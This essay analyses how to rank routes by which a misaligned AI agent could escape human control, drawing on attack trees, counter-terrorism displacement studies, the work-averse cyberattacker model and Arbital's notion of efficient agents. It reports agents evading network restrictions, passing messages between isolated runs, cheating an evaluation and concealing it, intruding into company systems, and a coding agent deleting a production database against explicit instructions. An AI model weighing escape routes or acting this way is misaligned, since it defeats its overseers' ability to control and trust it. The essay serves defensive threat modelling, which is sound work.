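# Ranking the routes to AI loss of control by what an efficient attacker would choose

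## Loss of control and the two ways of ranking its causes

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. Researchers have described many ways this could happen. An AI system might break into computers, persuade people to help it, or gather so much money and computing power that it became difficult to switch off. Nobody has the staff or time to test for all of these equally, so people have to decide which matter most. Most published answers are lists drawn up by experts. Another approach is to assume that a capable AI system is working against its developers, and ask which methods would take it the least effort and work most reliably. Parts of this argument and some partial comparisons are in print, but nobody appears to have published a complete ranking made this way.

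An AI agent is a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight. It carries out complex tasks, uses tools and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web. This roughly follows the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts. In the report, "capabilities" are the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, and "propensity" is its tendency to use those capabilities in one way or another. A misaligned agent has a propensity to plan and act towards goals its developers did not intend. Such goals can arise without anyone wanting them. In one experiment described in the report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old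 spot.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that robustly pursues its developers' aims will stay controllable, but that a misaligned system may also stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. Whether any safeguards would be good enough for a very capable system is disputed.

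According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, severe loss of control requires a system that can undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that much the same three conditions had met that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's brief on the episode, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concerns agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. No human directed the individual steps. The agents got around network restrictions and passed messages between runs that OpenAI had intended to keep apart. They also cheated in an evaluation, tried to cover this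 up, and broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

People disagree about what kind of failure this was. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a lapse of corporate oversight as a fault in the model, and that talk of "loss of control" obscures ordinary company liability. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who have largely read the year's incidents as a crisis of alignment. The panel's position is less one-sided than its critics suggest. It saw the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson, but its graver worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt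 goals of their own and conceal what they do.

### Kinds and degrees of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes passive from active loss of control. Passive loss of control happens when people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Active loss of control happens when a system behaves in ways that undermine control, such as concealing its actions or resisting shutdown, sometimes because a person told it to. Researchers have focused most on active loss of control that no human intended, and Uuk and colleagues study only this kind. Reasoning about what an attacker would choose applies only to active loss of control, since the passive kind may involve no attacker.

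Losses of control also differ greatly in size. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies in search of scenarios detailed enough to compare. They found 40 that fit at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control, and only 12 concrete enough for them to put a price on the outcome. They then placed the 12 on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. From this they derived three degrees:

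- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. That figure is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government assessment of what counts as a national-level event.

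The three degrees are more useful as vocabulary than as measurement. Stix and colleagues had little information about persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence. Their graph therefore cannot show a disaster that is severe but brief, or a mild one that nobody manages to end. The least costly of their 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, far above the $1.4 billion line, so none of the 12 is a deviation in their sense. Deviation seems to fit everyday accidents better, such as a case they mention in which an AI coding system wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing.

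Whether the wiped database was a loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and Stix and colleagues think present-day accidents could qualify under that wording. Such accidents could not qualify under the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noted that this left unclear whether the definition covers control that people could regain only at extreme cost. The 2026 edition includes that case, requiring that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. The UN panel's definition, that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, is closer to the European one.

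Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that the problem is more than wording, because most writers on the subject discuss losing control without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people can lose control over things they care about, such as a dependable food supply, without any AI system gaining control of anything. One of their examples is courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. They accept that loss of control in this sense is already possible and has been for a long time.

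This definition is too broad to help much in picking out catastrophes, but it exposes a gap in the narrower ones. Chin and colleagues observe that writers often imply that losing control of an AI system leads to losing control of what happens in the world, but that it is not always clear how, concretely, this would happen. Describing the routes an AI system might take is an attempt to fill that gap.

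### Instrumental convergence

The usual explanation of why a misaligned agent would seek power is instrumental convergence, a thesis that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. An agent built to prove theorems and an agent built to run a shipping company would both do better with more computing power and more money, and neither could make further progress if somebody switched it off. An agent can therefore have reason to protect itself and gather resources without valuing survival or power for their own sake. A 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues, cited by Uuk and colleagues, gives the idea some mathematical support. It concerns reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, and shows that for most of the reward functions such an agent might have, the optimal behaviour is to seek power, in the sense of keeping a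 range of options available.

The thesis is about what would be useful to an agent, but a real system may not notice what is useful or act on it. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. The rating is not an estimate of probability, and the systems studied are now well behind the frontier.

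Instrumental convergence also does not imply any ranking of cyber intrusion, persuasion and lawful purchase as ways to acquire resources. Computing power is just as useful to an agent that bought it as to one that stole it or persuaded somebody to grant it.

### Routes, outcomes and capabilities

A route is a broad category of methods an AI might use to escape human control, such as cyber intrusion or persuasion. An outcome is the resulting state of the world, and a capability is something the AI can do, whether or not it ever does it. The three are easy to confuse in published lists.

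Stix and colleagues, for example, sorted their 12 scenarios by outcome into seven "threat categories". Four scenarios ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in disruption of critical infrastructure. War, economic disruption, "cybersecurity incident" and "human manipulation" accounted for one each. Manipulation, however, is more naturally a means than an outcome, since an AI system might manipulate people to start a war, which has its own category. Stix and colleagues sorted by outcome because most scenarios involved several mechanisms, often cascading, which they found largely impossible to separate consistently. Anyone who tries to rank routes will face the same difficulty.

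Mixing outcomes, routes and capabilities makes a ranking much less useful. Placing extinction above a cybersecurity incident does little to help a defender if the incident is how the extinction would begin. Situational awareness, a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances (including whether it is being tested), would help an agent along practically any route, so it makes little sense to rank it above or below persuasion. Great skill at a method also does not make that method the best choice. An agent that excels at breaking into computers may have no reason to do so if its operators have already given it the access it needs.

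### Modelling the attacker or compiling concerns

The more common way to decide which dangers deserve attention is to compile a threat list. Experts pool their judgement, the scenarios they have read and the concerns of earlier writers, without modelling what an attacker would choose. They can do this without a theory of how a misaligned agent thinks, include passive loss of control, and draw on people from quite different fields. However, an item may rank high because it is vivid, or because researchers have already found a way to study it. In the selection of Uuk and colleagues, seven assessments relate to strategic deception and only two to autonomous replication, a system's ability to create and maintain copies of itself. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for influence and did not aim to be exhaustive, so these counts show only roughly where research has gone, and they don't show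 which of the two would serve a misaligned agent better.

Attacker-efficiency reasoning ranks routes by how strongly a capable, misaligned agent would prefer them. The analyst assumes the agent has certain goals and capabilities, then estimates the effort and resources each route would take and how likely it is to succeed. A widely studied danger can rank lower if a duller method achieves the same thing with less risk of discovery. This approach requires more assumptions. The agent has to be good at choosing between routes, and in the most demanding version it is instrumentally efficient, which means that its strategy always does at least as well, by its own goals, as the best one you can think of. The analyst also has to judge what each route would take from the point of view of a system that may be unlike any attacker people have dealt with before.

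The choice between the two rankings determines where limited testing and defence go. The European Code lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, and most leading developers now test new models for at least some of the relevant capabilities. Uuk and colleagues observe that guarding against every imaginable risk would exhaust a society's resources, so regulators need a procedure for setting priorities. If that procedure is a threat list, an easy route that few experts have written about may go unguarded. A mistaken model of the attacker could do as much damage by drawing effort away from a danger that the experts had correctly identified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

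Uuk and colleagues set priorities by the strength of the evidence. They advise regulators to favour behavioural tests of deception over tests of what a model knows about itself, because behavioural tests have given the most robust results. Robust results are a good reason to prefer one test to another, but they are irrelevant to whether a misaligned agent would rely on deception.

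## Attacker models in security and counter-terrorism, and how well they predicted

Security specialists have tried since at least the 1990s to work out which method an attacker would choose, and economists began asking the same about terrorists earlier. Both groups studied human attackers, but their work is the closest thing to a track record for reasoning about what an efficient attacker would do. The models have done fairly well at predicting how attackers respond when one method becomes harder to use. There is much less evidence that anyone can identify an attacker's preferred method in advance.

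### Attack trees

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, complains in the *Attack Trees* chapter of *Secrets and Lies* that people usually list threats until they run out of ideas, and then an attacker surprises them with one they missed. His favourite example is a gang of Californian art thieves who went in through the walls of houses whose owners had put alarms on the doors and windows. Schneier devised the attack tree to list threats more methodically.

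An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into the steps that could achieve it. At an "or" node the attacker needs only one of the alternatives underneath, and at an "and" node the attacker needs all of them. The analyst gives each single step at the bottom, called a leaf, a value such as its cost in dollars, and then works out the costs further up the tree. An "or" node takes the cost of its cheapest alternative, because the attacker can ignore the rest. An "and" node takes the sum, because the attacker has to pay for every step.

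Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, used the example of opening a safe. A year earlier, Schneier (1998), in *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, a patent, had put a price on every step:

- Open the safe ("or"): $10,000
  - Cut it open: $10,000
  - Pick the lock: $30,000
  - Persuade the installer to install it badly: $100,000
  - Learn the combination ("or"): $20,000
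    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from someone who knows it ("or"): $20,000
      - Threats: $20,000
      - A bribe: $60,000
      - Blackmail: $100,000
      - Eavesdropping ("and"): $60,000, made up of $20,000 to listen and $40,000 to get the person to say it

Eavesdropping is the only "and" node, so its cost is the sum of its two steps, $60,000. Threats are cheaper at $20,000, so that becomes the cost of getting the combination from a person, and also the cost of learning it by any means. Cutting the safe open costs only $10,000, so that is the cost at the top node.

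In the 1999 article, Schneier asks what an attacker without special equipment would do, which rules out cutting the safe. The cheapest attack is then a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes a threat at $60,000, "presumably to hire the thugs to do the threatening". The arithmetic is right, but the patent reverses the two original prices, with threats at $20,000 and a bribe at $60,000. On the patent's figures the pay rise would achieve nothing, because threats would already be the cheapest attack. The swap doesn't affect the method, since Schneier warns that all the numbers are only examples, but it shows that a defence can go from useful to worthless when the order of two uncertain estimates is reversed.

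On the article's figures, adding $60,000 to the cost of the bribe adds only $40,000 to the cost of the attack, because the attacker switches to threats. An attacker who owned cutting equipment and could open the safe for $10,000 would not be affected. Schneier therefore insists that a tree is of little use without knowledge of the attacker. The same tree gives a different ranking for organised criminals, who can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, than for bored graduate students testing a system, who will usually stay within the law.

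His other main example is an email encryption program. People worried about the length of its encryption keys, but an attacker had many cheaper ways to read a message than breaking the encryption, so longer keys did little to make the whole system more secure. Results like this attract people to attacker-efficiency reasoning.

The method works less well with probabilities. In the patent, Schneier also gives each step a chance of success, and proposes multiplying the chances at an "and" node and adding them at an "or" node, provided the steps are independent. Adding is correct only for events that cannot happen together. With his own figures, the rule gives a 262% chance of opening the safe. For independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is one attempt's chance of success. That comes to about 98% for an attacker who tries every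 method. An attacker who picks only one does best by cutting the safe open, which has an 80% chance of success.

Adding up costs can also give the wrong answer. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) proves that working upwards from the leaves is correct as long as no step appears in more than one place. When branches share steps, finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the trees grow. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) gives the example of an intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then an office door, both of which open with the same forged badge. Adding the costs of the two steps counts the badge twice and so overstates the total. The same happens with any skill or access that serves several stages of a plan.

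An attack tree can also omit attacks that nobody has thought of. Schneier suggests adding "unknown attack" entries below the "or" nodes and assigning them a low cost if the analyst has searched briefly and a high cost if the search was long. Since the attacker takes the cheapest alternative, a missing entry can make the true cost lower than the calculated one, but not higher. If the listed costs are right, the cost calculated at the top of the tree is the most that a well-informed attacker would have to pay.

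### Bioterrorism and the adversary who chooses

Another version of the tree in the patent gives the probability that the attacker will try each method: 30% each for cutting the safe and picking the lock, 25% for learning the combination and 15% for the installer. Such figures treat the attacker's choice as random. A dispute over the same practice began when the US Department of Homeland Security published its first assessment of bioterrorism risk in 2006.

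The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review the department had requested, was highly critical. It describes mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, and models far more detailed than the data could justify. The reviewers also judged the assessment's approach to the probabilities of terrorists' decisions incomplete, and they advised the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist can compare two towns and pick the weaker, so strengthening one town can make an attack on the other more likely.

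With Schneier's invented figures for attacks on a safe, the benefit of a defence depends on how the attacker chooses a method. Multiplying the probability that the attacker tries each method by its chance of success, then adding the results, gives the attacker a 53% chance of opening the safe. If the owner buys a safe that nobody can cut, this drops to 29%, because the attacker still tries to cut it 30% of the time and now fails. An attacker who chooses the most reliable method would have an 80% chance of cutting open the old safe and a 70% chance of picking the lock on the new one. The new safe reduces the risk by 24 percentage points in the first calculation but only 10 in the second.

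Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley published a model of the second kind in 2010. The defender first decides what to protect, the attacker then makes a choice, and the defender responds to the attack. Chance determines only things such as whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. They demonstrated the model on a bioterrorism problem with made-up data, which shows how to do the calculation but not whether terrorists behave that way. Ezell and Collins (2010) replied in the same journal with *Response to Parnell, Smith, and Moxley, Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*. The argument continued in several more articles, including one that GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* lists as "The Elephant in the Room Is Called Game Theory".

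A common objection to these models is that they assume too much about the attacker's values. In standard game theory, each side knows the other's goals and options, and knows that the other knows its own. Real defenders seldom know this much. A defender who assumed that a terrorist group wanted to kill as many people as possible, when it actually wanted publicity or hostages to bargain with, would calculate the best plan for the wrong goal.

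Adversarial risk analysis, which combines game theory and risk analysis, does not need this assumption of common knowledge, as *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains. The defender can consider several possible attackers, work out what each would choose, and weight those choices by how likely each attacker is. In the safe example, an attacker with cutting equipment would cut, and one without it would use threats. A defender who thought the two equally likely would expect each method half the time. The model again includes probabilities, but they now change whenever a new defence changes how hard or expensive each method is.

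Attackers' goals are still hard to estimate. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes judging the likelihood of other people's actions as the recurrent problem of decision analysis. The National Academies text suggests also learning from exercises in which a "red team" plays the terrorists and tries to win. A red team can find plans that a modeller missed, though its members bring their own values and habits to the exercise. The unintended goals of a misaligned AI agent would be even harder to estimate.

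Mass-casualty bioterrorism is too rare for anyone to check either kind of model against a long run of outcomes. Researchers have learned more from attacks over the internet, which happen all the time.

### Attacks that do not pay

Most internet users seem to come through each year unharmed. This is hard to explain if a user is only as safe as the weakest link in their defences, as computer-security advice often assumes. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that an attacker who targets people in bulk must make a profit on average over everyone attacked, so it isn't enough for the attack to be profitable in some particular case.

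Florêncio and Herley write that many attacks cannot be made profitable "even when many profitable targets exist". Their example is the name of a dog. Knowing it may occasionally open somebody's bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that each name cost a dollar to find and that one in ten thousand opened an account with $1,000 in it. The attacker would spend $1 million to steal $100,000. A hundred of those people would have been easy and profitable victims, but the attacker had no cheap way to tell who they were.

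*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds a distinction between scalable and targeted attacks. A scalable attack takes nearly the same effort however many people it reaches. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so it reaches far fewer people and the attacker needs victims of well above average value. That value must also be visible and concentrated in a few people.

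These economic arguments, illustrated with worked examples, explain a fact that was already well known rather than forecasting it. Low harm could also have other causes, such as banks stopping suspicious payments. But the arguments do undermine the assumption, common in threat lists, that somebody will carry out an attack because it is possible and would work.

### The work-averse attacker

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) point out in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that mass attackers do not use every vulnerability they could. Earlier research had found that about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases, or 0.2%, accounted for the real risk from attacks on the web. Standard advice on cyber risk is nonetheless to fix every severe vulnerability in a system, on the assumption that an attacker who can use a flaw eventually will.

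Their explanation is about fixed costs. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Developing one is expensive, but keeping it in use costs very little. Its value falls slowly as people update their machines. An attacker who dislikes unnecessary work should therefore go on using the old exploit until the income from it has dropped far enough to justify paying for a new one. Under some simplifying assumptions, Allodi and colleagues derive the best time to switch:

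T* = (1/δ) · ln[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · Δθ · N ]

Here C is the cost of developing the new exploit, r is the revenue from each machine, and N is the number of target machines. Δθ is the additional share of them the new exploit would reach, λ is the rate at which owners patch their systems, and δ is how heavily the attacker discounts future income. The formula applies when the expression in square brackets is at least 1, because otherwise the waiting time would be negative. The wait grows with the development cost and shrinks with the number of newly reachable machines.

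The model predicts that mass attackers will normally use only one exploit per version of a program, because a second reaches no new machines. It also predicts that they will prefer vulnerabilities that are simple to exploit and will wait more than 100 days between one exploit and the next.

Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from the security company Symantec, which cover more than a million computers for up to three years each. They could not observe when attackers adopted a new exploit, so they used the delay between successive attacks on similar machines as a proxy. Their analysis has 2,324,500 observations, each describing a pair of attacks. The paper's subtitle refers to "two million attack signatures", but the underlying data contain 1,573 distinct signatures, of which they dropped 112 because each could refer to more than one vulnerability.

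The pattern broadly matched the prediction. In all four kinds of software studied, the most common sequence was an attack on a vulnerability followed by another attack on the same one. A machine became as likely to receive an attack on a new vulnerability as on the old one only after about 800 days. Even among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

For server software, the data did not clearly separate new attacks on the same version from new attacks on a different one, and for Internet Explorer, the order was the reverse of the prediction. Allodi and colleagues traced the reversal to one pair of vulnerabilities for which the second exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the first. The copy took almost no work to make, so a work-averse attacker had no reason to avoid making it. With that pair removed, the predicted order returned. The explanation is persuasive,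 although the researchers looked for it only after the prediction had failed.

With controls for country and type of user, the ordinary regression also explains only about 13% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of machines attacked. Every coefficient is statistically significant, but this adds little because the sample is so large. The simplest version, which has no controls, gives the wrong sign for the effect of time.

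Work aversion may not explain the pattern either. Allodi and colleagues consider whether the few people skilled enough to write working exploits are too busy, but think this fits badly with the many sellers competing in underground exploit markets. Delays could also occur if attackers have trouble finding the suppliers they need. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market to study what drives the adoption of new attacks. For an attacker who rents an exploit there, the relevant cost is the market price, which may be much lower than the cost of developing one.

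*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, is sometimes useful as a check, but it is not an independent replication because it used the same Symantec platform. It found that one vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks on each software version, and that an exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it. Allodi and Massacci had built the model to explain patterns they had already observed. In the 2021 paper, Allodi and colleagues say they would welcome replications with data from other security companies.

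The records include only attacks that Symantec's products recognised. This matters for loss of control because a careful attacker who avoided detection would be missing from them. Most of the specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets, which the researchers call advanced persistent threats, would be missing too. Not all criminals are slow to change, either. Allodi and colleagues mention that people who attack chip-and-PIN payment cards have only a few exploits but update them rapidly.

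### Metal detectors and displacement

An attacker who finds one method blocked may give up, or may move to another target or method. The second response is called displacement, and the best-known evidence for it comes from aircraft hijacking. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and the economist William Landes found in a 1978 study that far fewer hijackings followed. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler suspected that the detectors had other effects too. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders says that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as businesses do, so they will turn to similar kinds of attack if one kind requires more resources than before.

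Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, found that metal detectors had reduced hijackings but increased other hostage-taking, and that international agreements against terrorism had no discernible effect. We would expect this difference if attackers respond to how hard an attack is. A detector makes it harder to carry a weapon onto a plane, but an agreement that governments have incentives to break may not make any attack harder.

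*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) evaluated six policies using quarterly figures on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. It used vector autoregression, which relates the number of attacks of each type to the past numbers of every type, to follow how a change in one type of attack spreads to the others. It combined this with intervention analysis, which tests for a shift in the figures when a policy begins. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, while kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations rose.

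Enders and Sandler found both substitutes, which are methods that attackers switch between, and complements, which rise and fall together. A defence against one complement also reduces the other. This could happen when two methods share a step in an attack tree, because making that step harder makes both methods harder. If they share no steps, an attacker can respond to a defence against one by switching to the other.

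Later work supports the fall in hijackings more firmly than the displacement. *Testing a rational choice model* applied survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of a new event changes over time, to hijackings before 1986. New attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints made capture more certain. This is good evidence that would-be hijackers responded to the chance of failure, but a drop in hijackings alone cannot show what they did instead.

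Public Safety Canada summarises a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. The review accepted that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but said only that a shift to other kinds of terrorism "may" occur. Some other measures showed no benefit or may have increased terrorism. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, rates airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings. That rating does not take into account whether would-be hijackers gave up or turned to other crimes, such as kidnapping.

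The displacement studies also have a weakness that more careful statistics cannot fully fix. They count attacks by type across the world, so if hijackings fall and kidnappings rise, the same groups may have switched, or different groups may have become more active for unrelated reasons. Other events around 1973 could also have affected both counts. Enders and Sandler's finding is plausible and fits the earlier result, but they produced that result too, with a third researcher, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

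Economists have nevertheless adopted the basic idea. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes modern models in which the government moves first and the terrorists choose their attacks in response. Defensive measures make an attack harder to carry out or less likely to succeed. Governments can also destroy a group's resources, or make non-violent action easier so that the group switches to methods the government prefers.

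### From human attackers to AI agents

How much of this applies to a misaligned AI agent depends partly on why human attackers leave so many opportunities unused. In the work-averse model, they do so because developing a new attack takes effort. Allodi and colleagues note that if this effort fell to zero, their model would allow the all-powerful attacker of traditional security theory, who can take up a new exploit at any time, even for a small gain. The Internet Explorer case was a small example of this. Their data date from 2013 and earlier, when writing an exploit took scarce human expertise. If an AI agent can do the same work with little effort, it may not ignore the 99.8% of known vulnerabilities that human attackers did.

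Most of the evidence about unused attacks concerns criminals who want a little money from each of many people. An agent trying to escape its developer's control has perhaps one organisation to deal with, and success there could be worth a great deal to it. In the terms of *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that organisation is a visible target of very high value, which justifies effort on a single victim. Methods that would lose money for a mass attacker could make sense for such an agent. The evidence on human attackers is thinnest for this kind of case.

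Displacement is easier to carry over to AI, because it requires only an attacker with a goal, more than one way to reach it, and some idea of how hard each would be. A developer who makes cyber intrusion harder and then sees fewer attempts at it would still need to look at persuasion and resource acquisition to know whether the overall danger had fallen. A ranking of routes also holds only for the defences in place when it was made. Each time a developer closes the easiest route, another becomes the easiest, and it may be one that nobody had studied much because it used to rank second.

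For the models to work, the hijackers and criminals in these studies needed only to notice that one method had become harder or that an old one was still worthwhile. They did not have to be instrumentally efficient. Predicting which method an attacker will choose first, out of everything possible, requires a much stronger assumption about how well the attacker chooses.

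## The efficient agent and what can be inferred about its choices

We can predict an attacker's first choice only if the attacker chooses very well. Writers on AI risk call such an agent "efficient". *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained AI alignment and mathematics, defines an agent as efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. Knowing that an agent is efficient lets us rule out many things it might do, but it is much harder to say what it will do instead.

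An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction in which its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligent system might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you shouldn't expect to know in advance that it will guess 10% too high, because it could follow your reasoning and correct its guess. Arbital compares this to the price of a heavily traded share. The price may be badly wrong, but people cannot reliably predict which way it will move over the next month.

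Instrumental efficiency is about strategies. An agent has it, relative to you, if its strategy always achieves at least as much utility or expected utility as the best strategy you can think of in the same domain. Utility is a numerical measure of how well an outcome satisfies the agent's own preferences. Expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If V(s) is the expected utility of a strategy s, and a is the strategy the agent chooses, then:

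V(a) ≥ V(s) for every strategy s that you can think of

Efficiency is relative to the observer. An ordinary chess player should treat a modern chess program as efficient, but a grandmaster with hours to study the position might find a better move. Efficiency is also specific to a domain, since a program that is efficient at chess may be hopeless at investing. Arbital uses "efficient" without qualification only for an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, and describes such an agent as almost surely superintelligent.

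The definitions also implicitly require the agent to be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any you use, and to consider at least as wide a range of strategies as you can. A defender who keeps secrets can make the first requirement hard to meet. Suppose a company sets up a decoy server that looks valuable and alerts the staff when anyone touches it. The company can predict that an agent will overestimate the value of that server, so the agent is not efficient relative to the company, however clever it is. It might still be efficient relative to an outside analyst who doesn't know about the decoy.

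### Rejecting a wasteful plan

Arbital illustrates the main inference with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody predicts that it will use strategy X, which should produce M paperclips, and you can think of a strategy Y that should produce a larger number, N. If the system is efficient relative to you, one of these should be true:

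- It will not use X.
- It will use X, because Y has a flaw that you missed.
- It will use X, because X is better than you thought.

If an efficient system uses X, then V(X) is at least as large as V(Y). You had estimated V(X) at M and V(Y) at N, which is larger than M. So Y must be worth less than N, or X must be worth more than M, or both.

Suppose an analyst estimates that an agent seeking more computing power has a 40% chance of getting it by breaking into a company's servers, and a 70% chance of getting the same amount by asking its operators. If failure would be equally bad for the agent either way, an efficient agent should not break in. If it does so anyway, perhaps the operators would have refused, or perhaps the stolen computing power was more useful because nobody would monitor its use.

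The inference does not show that the agent will ask. It might have a third method that neither analyst has considered.

Arbital recommends usually leaving out the two exceptions and saying only that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't do X, because Y would produce more paperclips. Otherwise people can keep defending an implausible prediction by imagining hidden flaws in the better plan. This shortcut is reasonable when Y is obviously better, but risky when the estimates for X and Y are close or uncertain. For example, swapping Schneier's invented prices for a bribe and a threat changed which attack was cheapest.

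The analyst could also be wrong about a real misaligned agent's goal. The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment, so its goal is known by definition. If a real agent does something that looks wasteful, it may be pursuing a goal that nobody has identified, and the action may not be wasteful for that goal.

### The chess engine

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares chess engines from 1985 and 2015. A moderately strong amateur could beat the 1985 engine, and might notice that it moved its queen more often than it needed to and use this habit to predict its moves. By 2015, engines had improved so much that an ordinary player could no longer find such habits without a computer's help. Such a player could explain a move only by saying that it probably helped the engine win.

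The metaphor in the title is a machine that looks into the future, checks how many paperclips would follow from each possible action, and always takes the action that leads to the most. It is meant to stop people from imagining a mind that they could charm or argue with. People who picture the paperclip maximiser as a person tend to imagine persuading it that trade with humans would be more productive. With the machine in mind, they are more likely to ask whether trade would lead to more paperclips. But the metaphor exaggerates what an efficient agent can do. The machine could instantly find any encryption key, whereas an efficient agent only has to do as well as the best method you can think of.

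You cannot predict every move of a chess engine that is much better than you, because if you could, you could play as well as it does. But you can predict that it will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this combination after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write convincingly about characters far more intelligent than himself. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with a recent engine, Stockfish 17.

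You can be surer of the result than of the moves that produce it. Arbital explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. On each turn, you give every legal move a probability, such as 5% each if there are 20 moves and you have no idea which is best. A hypothetical program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you should expect a much harder game against Deep Blue.

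How you should react to an unexpected move also depends on which program made it. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realised, and you should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a bad one, and you should expect to win sooner. A security team faces a similar question when an AI agent does something apparently pointless. If the agent is efficient, the team should become more worried, but if it often makes mistakes, the same behaviour may be harmless. The team cannot tell from the action alone which kind of agent it has.

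Chess engines do not quite fit the definition. According to Arbital, even programs far better than any human player sometimes make moves that look like mistakes and really are. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, an online post, argues that an engine can dominate the game without playing perfectly. One weakness it discusses is the fortress, a position in which the weaker side cannot win but the stronger side cannot break through. Another is the very long chess problem in which every move is forced, where people can see the solution but an engine has too many possibilities to search. A commenter thought it would be fairly easy to build a version of Stockfish that handled fortresses but was slightly weaker overall.

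If that is right, a chess engine can win more games by keeping a flaw that people can see. An AI agent with limited time and computing power might likewise leave some predictable errors uncorrected because it would gain more by using those resources elsewhere. An agent that wins repeatedly could therefore still have such errors, and an analyst who spotted one could not conclude that the agent was weak.

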